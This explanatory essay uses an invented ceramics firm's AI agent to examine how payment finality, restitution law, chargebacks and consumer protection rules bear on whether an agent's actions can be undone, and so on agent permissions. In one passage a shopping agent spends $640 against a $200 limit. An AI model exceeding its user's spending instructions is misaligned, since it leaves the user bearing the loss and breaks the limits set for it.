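# Legal and institutional reversibility as an input to AI agent permissions

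## What does it mean for an AI agent's action to be reversible?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools to achieve a goal someone has given it, such as paying this month's invoices or filing the annual return by Friday. The model works out the steps and carries them out through tool calls. Each tool call is one request to a program or service, for example to send a payment or delete a file. A permission is a rule that determines whether the agent may take an action alone, must ask a person first, or may not take it at all.

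Every request for approval uses up some of a person's limited attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About a fifth of those who answered the questions on permissions said they approve requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

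Designers look for actions that an agent can take without asking, and actions that someone could undo are obvious candidates. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one common arrangement, the approval gate. Rules block plainly dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on how easily someone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Practitioners already make similar distinctions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, while 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, a program that keeps the version history of files, to make mistakes recoverable.

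Checking for a backup is a sensible way to decide whether a change to a file on a developer's own machine can be reversed. But agents now also pay suppliers, file documents with public registers and publish in their owners' names, and a backup shows very little about whether those actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes the general point that an agent's permission to call a tool doesn't show whether a mistake made with the tool can be put right.

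### Physical, legal and practical reversibility

An action is *physically reversible* if an available operation can restore the thing or record it changed to its earlier state. It is *legally reversible* if a law, a court or a contract allows someone to cancel its legal effect. It is *institutionally reversible* if an organisation's own rules or procedures allow someone to undo it, as a card network's do for some disputed payments. Institutional reversibility belongs with legal reversibility because both depend on rules that the agent's owner did not write and cannot change. An action is *practically reversible* if someone can in fact return the people affected close to their earlier position, in time and at a cost they can bear.

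An action is often reversible in one of these senses but not another. Pellow Ceramics, an invented company, employs eight people and sells tableware to shops. Its agent has access to the company's bank account, the public company register's filing service, and the company's social media page. In one week, the agent makes a mistake with each.

Suppose Pellow's AI agent pays the glaze supplier's £4,800 invoice twice. If the payment system can't reverse payments, the second payment is physically irreversible, and the money can return only as a new payment. The payment is still legally reversible, because English and American law, among others, generally give someone who pays by mistake a claim to recover the money. Whether it is practically reversible depends on the supplier. An honest and solvent supplier would return the money within days. If the supplier became insolvent first, Pellow would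 have the same legal claim but would have to wait with the other creditors for a small fraction of the money.

On Wednesday the agent files the annual return with last year's list of shareholders. The filing is physically easy to reverse, because a clerk at the register could delete the entry in seconds. But suppose that under the register's rules an accepted return stays on the public record as the return for that year, and the company may only add a correction beside it. The filing is then legally irreversible. It is still undone in practice, because nobody looked the company up before the correction went in and the whole matter took Pellow twenty minutes.

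The agent's damaging action is Thursday's announcement, which tells Pellow's 3,000 followers that the company is dropping its best-selling range. One click deletes the post and leaves the page exactly as it was, and no contract or platform rule prevents the deletion. But by then a shop that buys a fifth of Pellow's output has placed its autumn order with another supplier.

A permission system that checked only for an undo command would have blocked the double payment, even though the money was returned within the week, and allowed the announcement, which lost the company a fifth of its sales.

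### What full restoration needs

Someone can fully restore an earlier state only if they have a record of it and the authority to put it back, the recovery window (the time within which a reversal is still possible) is open, and no one else has relied on the action in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi require all of these except the open recovery window for what they call exact restoration, and they make the window an optional entry in their descriptions of tools. That is reasonable enough for a private file, since a backup lasts until someone deletes it. But when reversal depends on a bank or a court, whether an action is reversible can depend entirely on the deadline.

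The record has to be complete, which is harder to check than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way of undoing a commit, the step by which Git saves a set of changes. It worked in the ordinary case. They then tried it on a commit that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. In both trials, it restored the files but not the markers recording that a merge was under way. Anyone who compared only the files would have concluded that the undo had succeeded.

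Knowing a record's earlier state does not give someone the authority to restore it. An audit log, for example, can show exactly what a record contained yesterday without letting its reader write it back. Waghmare and Sufi require that the person or agent concerned already be able to restore the state without anyone else's help. That standard suits software, but almost no legal act would meet it, because a bank, a registrar or a judge nearly always has to do something. For legal acts, a more useful test is whether that other party *must* reverse the action on request or merely *may*. Pellow has a right to its £4,800, which puts it in a much better position than a company that has to ask a favour, even if the same clerk would carry out the reversal in both cases.

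Recovery windows vary widely in length, and some close before an agent could use them. In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, a tool for updating a small database made each change final before it returned a result, so the standard rollback command had nothing to undo. The researchers could repair the record only because they had saved the old values beforehand.

Reliance is what other people do because they believe the action stands. It is the condition that software is least able to observe, and it can make the reversal itself a second mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. The rollback erased the second person's work in all four versions of the file they tried. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work. When both edits touched the same line, that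 method stopped and left the file alone, which is about the best it could do. They found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created by mistake made the database look as it had before but destroyed a row that someone had since added. A reversal must therefore preserve the legitimate changes made since the action, as well as undo the action itself.

Waghmare and Sufi rule out exact restoration once an outside party has seen the changed state, even if that party hasn't relied on it. This is right for secrets, because a competitor who has read Pellow's price list can't unread it, even if the competitor hasn't done anything with it yet. But it is too strict for the wrong list of shareholders, because a stranger who glanced at the list and moved on has lost nothing, and neither has Pellow.

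### Restoration, compensation and severity

Compensation, which includes refunds and corrections, is a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. The £4,800 that Pellow got back on Friday was compensation rather than a reversal. Its bank statement now shows two payments out and one in, and the company was short of the money for three days. If its rent payment bounced on Thursday as a result, the refund would not undo that.

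A refund button is weaker evidence that an action is reversible than it seems. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as repairable by compensation only if a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a cost that is limited and knowable beforehand. This requirement is sensible but incomplete, because they let the agent's owner decide what is acceptable. If the agent's mistake harms someone else, such as a customer whose order it cancelled, the owner's satisfaction with a refund is irrelevant.

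How bad a mistake was is a separate question from whether restoration or compensation is possible. An agent that switches off a hospital's paging system can switch it on again ten minutes later with every setting intact, but a patient may have died in the meantime waiting for a doctor. An irreversible loss can also be minor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly refuse to treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. How much harm a reversible action does depends heavily on how long it takes somebody to notice, and an undo command doesn't shorten that time.

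### Void acts, voidable acts and irreparable harm

Sometimes an act has no legal effect to reverse, a complication with no real counterpart in software. A void act never had legal effect, while a voidable act remains in effect unless a court cancels it or, for some contracts, the wronged party gives notice. If somebody forges the signature of Pellow's owner on a transfer of her shares, the transfer is void. If a supplier wins an order from Pellow by lying that its glaze is free of lead, the contract is voidable. It binds Pellow unless Pellow acts to cancel it, and Pellow may decide to keep the glaze.

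The difference between void and voidable acts matters most when a third person is involved. In English and American law, an owner can generally recover stolen goods even from an innocent buyer, because the thief had no title to pass on. If the owner was instead tricked into selling, the sale is voidable, and an innocent buyer who gets the goods from the trickster before the owner cancels ordinarily keeps them. So the right to cancel a voidable act can end suddenly when someone else relies on that act. Void acts are less vulnerable to this, but voidness concerns legal effect only. Money that left Pellow's account under a void contract is still in someone else's account, and Pellow has to get it back.

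A contract that an agent makes by mistake is not automatically void or voidable. If the agent misreads a price list and orders ten times too much clay, a seller who didn't know about the error ordinarily has a binding contract.

Courts also have a test for harm that money cannot repair. They must apply it before they know who is right, which puts them in a position rather like that of someone setting an agent's permissions. A preliminary injunction is a court order that typically stops one side from acting until the case is decided. To get one, the plaintiff normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. Bray (2026) explains in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that this means harm the court could not remedy later, even if the plaintiff won. His examples include selling a disputed pet, tearing down a disputed house and exporting a disputed Vermeer. Another is disclosing a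 trade secret, since an order forbidding disclosure would then be useless. An unpaid debt fails the test because a judgment can order payment with interest.

The test is therefore narrower than physical irreversibility. A crate of ordinary plates can't be restored once smashed, but money can buy another crate, so the law treats the harm as reparable. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nobody can restore the earlier position or when the available remedy is inadequate, and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is adequate. Pellow's announcement is an example of that uncertainty. The company lost its autumn order, and nobody can confidently estimate how many smaller customers also left because of the post.

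Bray also points out that a defendant can post a bond, money set aside to cover the plaintiff's losses. A large enough bond could reduce the irreparable injury to nothing, even though the threatened act stays the same. Whether harm is reparable thus depends partly on preparations made beforehand and not only on the kind of action. Similarly, whether an agent's change to a file is reversible depends partly on whether someone saved a copy.

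### Irreversible in what respect?

Every action is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. Sunstein's 2008 essay begins from the fact that time runs one way. If a government builds a highway in May, it can tear the road up later, but it can't change what happened on that land in May. By the same reasoning, Pellow's double payment would be irreversible even if the supplier had returned it within a minute, because the account was short £4,800 for that minute. A permission rule that requires approval for anything irreversible, without defining the term, would therefore cover every tool call that changes anything. But even Thursday's announcement looks reversible if it is described loosely enough, for example by noting only that the company had customers before it and still has customers now.

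In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) addresses the vagueness by distinguishing thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each sense, he identifies what sort of thing it applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. Whether the word evaluates matters for agents. If a bank transfer is labeled irreversible, a reader can't tell whether the software has no recall command or whether someone judged that getting the money back would be more trouble than it is worth.

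Sunstein answers the difficulty by asking what people who worry about irreversible harm have in mind. He finds that they mean a sizeable, lasting change for the worse, and that they have two distinct concerns. One is option value, the value of keeping choices open while information comes in. The other is that some losses are different in kind from anything offered in exchange. For example, the agent could mistake a display piece for stock and sell the first bowl that Pellow's founder ever fired. Refunding the buyer might not bring the bowl back, and a cheque for twice its price would be a different kind of thing from the bowl.

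This is helpful, but it doesn't give a designer much to measure. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, comes closer. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and how well a substitute can replace what was lost. Whether a substitute will do depends on whether people care about the particular thing or only its function. Any £4,800 can replace any other, but people value the founder's bowl almost entirely because it is that particular bowl. The cost of revoking also depends on who bears it. A supermarket chain would not notice being £4,800 short for a week, but a company of eight might be unable to pay somebody's wages.

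Researchers who use the word often leave all this unstated. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 scientific articles and found 91 that used the terms substantively. Three quarters of those gave no definition. Some used "irreversible" categorically, for an end such as extinction, and others relatively, for a change that nobody can reverse on the timescale people care about. The same ambiguity arises in classifying an agent's actions. Deleting a file with no copy is categorically irreversible, while a payment that Pellow will recover in court in two years is irreversible only in the relative sense, because the money won't be back in time for this month's payroll.

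A claim that an action is reversible should specify what someone would restore, for whom, by when and at what cost, so that others can check it. For example, they could check "The supplier will return the £4,800 within a week if we ask", but "Payments are reversible" is too vague to check.

Specifying in what respect an action is irreversible also shows what an agent loses by waiting. Sunstein warns that precautions have permanent costs too, so people usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". If Pellow's agent finishes the annual return on Friday afternoon and holds it over the weekend for approval, it misses the deadline, and approval on Monday can't make the return on time.

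## When is a payment final, and how can the money come back?

When Pellow's agent pays the glaze supplier, the payment goes through four stages. The agent instructs Pellow's bank to send £4,800 to a particular account. The bank accepts the instruction, which usually means it has checked the balance and committed to paying. In clearing, the two banks exchange the details and work out what one owes the other. In settlement, Pellow's bank hands over the money, typically through accounts that both banks hold at the central bank.

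A payment rail is a system that carries payments, such as a card network, a wire system or a blockchain. Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can revoke a completed payment under the rail's rules. This may not be when the money reaches the recipient's account. On Faster Payments, the UK's instant rail, the recipient can spend the money within seconds, but the banks settle with each other only three times a business day.

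Pellow loses the power to stop the payment before either of those things happens. Under British rules, a customer generally can't revoke an order once their bank has received it. The Swiss *Financial Market Infrastructure Ordinance* (2015), on droit-bilingue.ch, also treats irrevocability and settlement as separate events, and requires a payment system to specify when each occurs. An agent that sees "pending" on a banking screen therefore can't assume it still has time to cancel.

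Scheduled payments are the main exception. If the agent enters the invoice on Monday for payment on Friday, Pellow can normally cancel the payment until the end of Thursday, but it cannot cancel an immediate payment.

### Why payment systems want finality

A supplier that ships glaze once a payment arrives needs to know that the payment won't be reversed later. Banks need the same assurance. They use incoming money to make their own payments, so reversing one large transfer could leave several of them short.

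The international standard is Principle 8 of the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which committees of central banks and securities regulators published in 2012. It calls for clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day a payment is meant to take effect, or sooner where necessary. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) apply the same principle to clearing houses. They define final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, or the discharge of an obligation under the contract, and warn that waiting until the next business day creates risk for everyone owed money overnight.

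Finality is hardest to protect when a bank fails, because the liquidator would like to recover whatever the bank paid out that morning. Some countries' laws used to date an insolvency from the previous midnight, which put the whole day's payments at risk. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 removes that risk for the payment systems it protects, because an order that entered the system before insolvency proceedings opened binds the liquidator too. The system's rules must also set a moment after which neither a participant nor an outsider can revoke an order.

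### How the rails compare

If an American company's agent makes Pellow's mistake and pays an invoice twice, the company's chances of getting the money back depend a good deal on the payment rail the agent used.

The Automated Clearing House, or ACH, moves American payroll and bill payments between banks in batches. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, lets a sender reverse some mistaken payments with a second entry that takes the money back out of the recipient's account. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the sender must do this within five banking days of settlement, and only for specific errors. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* lists a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate and certain wrong dates. The bank also requires customers to act within 24 hours of discovering the error. The recipient must be notified but doesn't have to agree.

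The reversal can still fail. Nacha notes that the recipient's bank has no obligation to process it and may return it if the account doesn't have enough money. Reversals are also allowed only for clerical errors, such as the double payment. They don't cover a correctly made payment for ten tonnes of clay that the agent should never have ordered.

For other mistakes, the sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient's bank may refuse. According to Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), from 1 April 2025 the recipient's bank must report the status of such a request within ten banking days.

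ACH also lets a payee pull money from a payer's account, and these debits are easier to undo. A consumer's bank can return an unauthorised debit for 60 days after settlement, but a business usually has only until the second banking day. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, from the payments newsletter fintechpov, puts some ACH returns beside card chargebacks at the reversible end of its scale. That is fair for unauthorised debits from consumers, but it would mislead an agent about to send money from a company's account.

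Wires carry larger sums, one at a time. In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, sets the rules for cancelling them. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) gives New York's version. A sender can cancel if the notice reaches the bank in time for it to act before accepting the order. BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006) explains that after acceptance, the sender can cancel only if the receiving bank agrees or the wire system's rules allow it without the bank's agreement.

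Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, its agreement is enough to cancel the payment only if the order was unauthorised or resulted from a listed mistake, such as paying twice, paying someone with no right to the money, or paying too much. The sender may also have to cover the bank's losses and legal fees. A bank that says it has "recalled" a wire has usually only asked for the money back.

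Instant payment systems leave the sender almost no time to reconsider. FedNow, run by the Federal Reserve, and RTP, owned by a group of large banks, settle each payment within seconds at any hour. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank can decline.

When a Faster Payment goes to the wrong account, British banks start pursuing the money within two working days and aim to return it within 20 if the recipient doesn't dispute the claim. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse many fraud victims who were tricked into paying, up to £85,000, but an agent's honest mistake doesn't qualify. In the EU's instant credit transfer scheme, the payer's bank has ten banking business days to recall a duplicate or a payment caused by a technical fault. It has 13 months to recall a payment because of fraud, or to pass on a customer's recall request made for other reasons.

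Under American law, a consumer who sends money abroad through a remittance provider can cancel for any reason within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the recipient hasn't collected the money or received it in an account. The provider must then refund the full amount, including fees, within three business days. The right doesn't cover business payments, so an agent paying a company's foreign suppliers can't use it. It can also end within a minute if the money arrives that quickly.

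A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. A sender can often replace a bitcoin payment while it waits to enter a block by broadcasting a conflicting payment with a higher fee. Once the payment is in a block, each new block makes it harder to undo. Recipients of large sums commonly wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, ordinarily makes a payment final after about 13 minutes. From then on, only whoever controls the receiving address can send the money back.

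In one famous exception, most of Ethereum's users agreed in 2016 to change the ledger to undo the theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. A company that has paid an invoice twice can't expect users to change the ledger to return its money.

Even a willing recipient may be unable to return a payment. fintechpov describes an agent that pays a supplier in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, and sends it to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulated run succeeds. But the supplier may not control the address on that blockchain, in which case it can't return the money.

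The table leaves out card payments, where a cardholder can also dispute the purchase behind the payment.

| Rail | When the payment becomes final | Grounds for getting it back | Recovery window | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH payment sent by the payer | Settlement, subject to a later reversal | Wrong amount, wrong account, duplicate, certain wrong dates | 5 banking days after settlement | Recipient's bank may refuse; recipient's consent unnecessary |
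| ACH debit taken by the payee | Once the return deadline has passed | Insufficient funds, closed account, no authorisation | Usually 2 banking days; 60 calendar days for an unauthorised consumer debit | Nobody, if the payer's bank returns it in time |
| US wire | Acceptance by the recipient's bank | No authorisation, duplicate, wrong recipient, excess amount | No fixed period after acceptance | Recipient's bank, unless a system rule allows cancellation without it |
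| FedNow and RTP | Settlement, within seconds | Any reason, but only as a request | No guaranteed period | Recipient's bank, usually after asking the recipient |
| UK Faster Payments | For the payer, receipt of the order by the payer's bank | Payment to the wrong account, as a request | Bank starts within 2 working days; return within 20 if undisputed | Recipient |
| EU instant credit transfer | Completion, within 10 seconds | Duplicate, technical fault, fraud; other reasons as a request | 10 banking business days for a duplicate or technical fault; otherwise 13 months | Recipient's bank, and usually the recipient |
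| US consumer remittance | Delivery, or 30 minutes after the sender pays if that comes first | Any reason | 30 minutes, ending early on delivery | Nobody |
| Public blockchain | About 1 hour by convention for bitcoin; about 13 minutes for Ethereum | None under the ledger's rules | None after finality | Whoever controls the receiving address |

### Revoking a payment and claiming repayment

A payment rail's rules determine only whether the sender can take back the transfer. The law of restitution governs Pellow's claim to repayment of its second £4,800. In England, the company normally has six years to sue, starting when it discovers the mistake or reasonably could have.

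In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit restates New York's traditional rule that the recipient of a mistaken payment must repay it unless it has changed its position so much in reliance on the payment that repayment would be unjust. English law has a similar defence. If the glaze supplier honestly thought the extra £4,800 was its own and gave the money to a hospice, Pellow might not get it back.

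Pellow also has to know whom to sue. If its agent enters the wrong account number, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If those efforts fail and Pellow asks in writing, the bank must provide the information it has that is relevant to a claim. On a public blockchain, Pellow would have a similar legal claim against the recipient, but there may be no bank to ask for the recipient's name.

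### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It also sent them $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal of a loan that wasn't due for another three years.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how this happened. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and to divert the principal to an internal account. This required staff to enter that account in three fields, but they filled in only one. Three people approved the transaction, as the bank's procedure required, and all three believed one field was enough. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without stating the amount. The employee expected the interest to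 leave the bank, so he clicked "yes".

He found the error the next morning during a routine check, and Citibank began sending recall notices that afternoon, about 20 hours after the payment. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

Those ten had a strong reason to refuse. Investors widely believed Revlon was insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Citibank's mistake had paid the lenders three to five times what they could have got by selling. One might expect solvent, professional recipients to repay promptly, but these lenders could afford good lawyers and had a respectable argument.

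That argument was the discharge-for-value rule, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted the rule in 1991 in *Banque Worms*, after a bank mistakenly repaid nearly $2 million of its client's debt to a lender. The court reasoned that a creditor entitled to the money shouldn't have to wonder whether a wire is final. It thus used finality, which normally protects only the transfer, to help decide who kept the money.

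In February 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for Revlon's lenders in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Judge Jesse Furman described conflicting intuitions that people who receive money by mistake should generally return it, and that creditors who receive exactly what they are owed should generally be able to keep it. He let the lenders keep the money because each had received the exact amount Revlon owed it and, in his view, none had notice of the mistake.

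Furman had frozen the disputed money while he considered the case. After ruling for the lenders, he refused to keep it frozen during the appeal, as the American Bankruptcy Institute reported in *Judge Says Revlon Lenders Can Access Citi's Mistaken Loan Payment*. Citibank had warned that it might struggle to recover the money even if it won.

Citibank won its appeal in September 2022. The court gave two reasons, either of which would probably have surprised the lenders a year earlier. First, *Banque Worms* protects only a creditor entitled to payment at the time, and Revlon's lenders weren't entitled to their principal until 2023. Second, the lenders should have suspected a mistake. The loan agreement required advance notice of early repayment, and they had received none. Revlon also looked insolvent, its debt was trading at a steep discount, and four days before the payment it had offered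 to exchange other notes so that this loan would not fall due early.

The court's second reason depended on whether a prudent person who stood to lose something if the payment turned out to be a mistake would have made inquiries. The court imagined such a person because, as it acknowledged, the lenders had no incentive to ask. A lender who telephoned Citibank on the evening of 11 August would only have learned that the money wasn't really its own. The court considered the facts available to the lenders on the day of the payment, so Citibank's prompt recall notices the next day didn't count as a warning.

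The last holdouts agreed in December 2022 to return their share of the remaining $504 million, according to American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*. By then Citibank had been without the money for 28 months. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy that June, while the appeal was pending.

For about 19 of those months, the only judgment in the case allowed the lenders to keep the money. A lawyer relying on the latest court opinion would have called the payment legally irreversible in 2021 and reversible in October 2022, after the appeals court ruled, though the facts of the payment had not changed. An AI agent that labelled it "reversible" on the first morning would have been right in the end, but the label would not have helped a payer that needed the money back within a year.

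### Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin

Citibank needed the lenders' cooperation or a court order because the money was in other people's accounts. Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a much larger mistake in February 2026 and reversed nearly all of it the same day, because the accounts were entries in its own records.

On 6 February an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean crypto firm, entered small cash prizes from a promotion in bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb credited 249 customers with a total of about 620,000 bitcoin. Reuters' *South Korean crypto firm accidentally sends $44 billion in bitcoins to users* (2026) reported that the company restricted trading and withdrawals for 695 affected customers within 35 minutes.

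Bithumb credited customers with bitcoin it didn't have. In the third quarter of 2025, it had held 175 bitcoin of its own and 42,619 for its customers, and it had now credited about 15 times that many. A customer's balance on such an exchange is a number in the company's database, and trading between customers moves no bitcoin on the blockchain, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Bithumb's chief executive told lawmakers that staff had left out the usual multiple approvals during a system upgrade, according to Financial News's *'60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal' Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

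Bithumb could remove the coins without asking anyone because they were only entries in its database. It cancelled 99.7% of the mistaken credits that day. If customers had first moved large amounts to private wallets, Bithumb would have sent real bitcoin over a public blockchain, and editing its database would not have brought the coins back.

The remaining 0.3% amounted to 1,788 bitcoin, which customers had already sold to other people on the exchange. Bithumb left those trades in place and used company assets to cover the shortfall. It then tried to recover the money from the sellers. By 9 February it still hadn't recovered the equivalent of 125 coins, The Asia Business Daily reported. Some sellers had moved the proceeds to personal accounts, and others had mixed the money with their existing deposits and bought different cryptocurrencies.

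Four customers refused to repay, and Bithumb sued them in March. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026) writes in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* that the claims rest on Article 741 of South Korea's Civil Act, which requires people to return a benefit gained without legal cause at someone else's expense. A lawyer quoted in the article thought Bithumb had a strong case because the promotion had clearly stated the prizes, so the winners would have known they had received too much. Citibank's opponents, by contrast, could point to a debt that exactly matched the payment they received.

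Bithumb won the first two cases in August and a third in October, and all three judgments are now final (박, 2026, *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고*). The court is due to rule on the largest claim, for about 430 million won, on 19 January 2027, more than 11 months after the mistake. The four claims total about 644 million won, or less than half a million dollars.

The courts also have to decide what a seller must give back. South Korea's chief financial regulator said in February that recipients should in principle return the bitcoin itself. But in the 194-million-won case, the court ordered the customer to return the sale proceeds, The Block reported in *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error* (2026). The two remedies can differ widely in value if the price of bitcoin changes between the mistake and the judgment.

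Other customers lost money without receiving a mistaken credit. The sudden selling briefly pushed bitcoin's price on Bithumb down by about 15%. Some people sold in a panic, and the newspaper 경향신문 reported that the fall triggered forced liquidations, in which the exchange closed out the positions of about 30 people. Deleting the credits couldn't undo any of those trades. Bithumb promised customers who had sold cheaply the full difference in price plus 10%. By June, it had paid users about 2.5 billion won (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*), nearly four times the total it was claiming in court.

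## When can a purchase or trade made by an AI agent be cancelled or charged back?

A buyer who pays by card, unlike one who pays by wire or blockchain, has a way to take the money back even if the seller objects. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a purchase and the card network returns the payment.

Suppose Pellow has started selling a little tableware online, and a customer in Ohio tells her shopping agent to buy a dinner set for under $200. The agent buys Pellow's best set, for $640.

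### How a chargeback works

The customer first tells the bank that issued her card what went wrong. Visa and Mastercard typically allow 120 days for this. If she used a credit card, she can withhold the $640 while the bank investigates. If she used a debit card, the money has already left her account, and American law requires the bank to finish investigating within ten business days or give her a provisional credit while it continues for up to 90 days.

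Her bank sends the dispute through the card network with a code for the reason. The network takes $640 from Pellow's bank, which takes it from Pellow and usually adds a fee. Pellow has a few weeks to accept the loss or answer with evidence, such as a delivery receipt or the terms of the sale. Her bank decides whether that evidence is good enough. If the two banks still disagree, the network can rule on the dispute, but it charges the loser several hundred dollars, so disputes over a $640 purchase rarely go that far.

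If the customer wins, Pellow normally bears the loss and may have to pursue her to get the plates back. But her bank generally pays for fraud if it confirmed the buyer's identity at checkout, for instance with a code sent to her phone, and Pellow's bank pays if Pellow has gone out of business. If the customer loses, her bank takes back the provisional credit. A chargeback determines only where the card payment ends up, so Pellow could still sue her for the price if it thought the contract was valid.

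A buyer's chances of reversing a purchase made by her AI agent depend on her complaint. She could argue that she never authorised the payment, that the goods were wrong or never arrived, or that she has changed her mind. Using an agent makes the claim that she never authorised the payment much weaker, but barely affects a complaint about wrong or missing goods.

### Did the customer authorise the payment?

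In the United States, the rules depend on the type of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to training slides from NAPSA (2025), an association for adult protective services, the law behind it treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

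The law strongly protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. According to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes from then on. The bank can't hold a careless consumer liable for more than these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

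Under the official commentary on Regulation E, however, a consumer who gives her card or code to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable if that person goes beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. So the customer in Ohio would risk $50 if she wrote her PIN on her card and a thief took it, but probably the whole $640 if she gave the card to an agent with a $200 limit.

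Lawyers disagree about whether the co-worker rule covers software. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, held a symposium on the subject in autumn 2025. In *Agentic AI Payments*, published in January 2026, the association treats the question as open. It warns that giving an AI agent login details could shift the full loss to the consumer, and asks what would happen if an attacker took over the agent. The law firm Goodwin was far more confident in its June paper, *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, which calls the position between a user and their bank "largely settled". In Goodwin's view, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows unless the user had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

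The disagreement is about who made the transfer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the company that runs the software can be the disobedient co-worker, but the software can't. If the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably made the transfer herself, as she would have with a browser. She pays on either view, so Goodwin's conclusion is more likely for an agent that simply overspends. The bankers' doubts are stronger when an attacker hijacks the agent, because Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery.

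Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, suggests that banks might have to pay after all. Regulation E requires a bank to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones. That seems hard to apply to the dinner set, because the bank paid the $640 it was instructed to pay and the mistake happened before the instruction reached it.

The customer does have one practical advantage. The bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer, so missing records hurt the bank's case.

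Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct reasonably leads others to believe that someone may act for her. An agent that uses her login and saved card at Pellow's checkout seems very much to have apparent authority. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls its application to AI agents unclear at best.

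Consumer advocates haven't offered a developed reading of the law that puts the loss on banks. In a letter to Congress in August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) said that consumer protection law applies whether or not a company uses AI, and asked lawmakers to monitor how the law is working for agents. The letter defends the existing rules, under which the customer may well bear the loss. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recognized this problem in March and asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to change Regulation E so that people who use approved agents keep their right to have errors corrected.

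The bureau had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents by November, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Chargeflow sells chargeback software to merchants, so it has an interest in the subject. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that this wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

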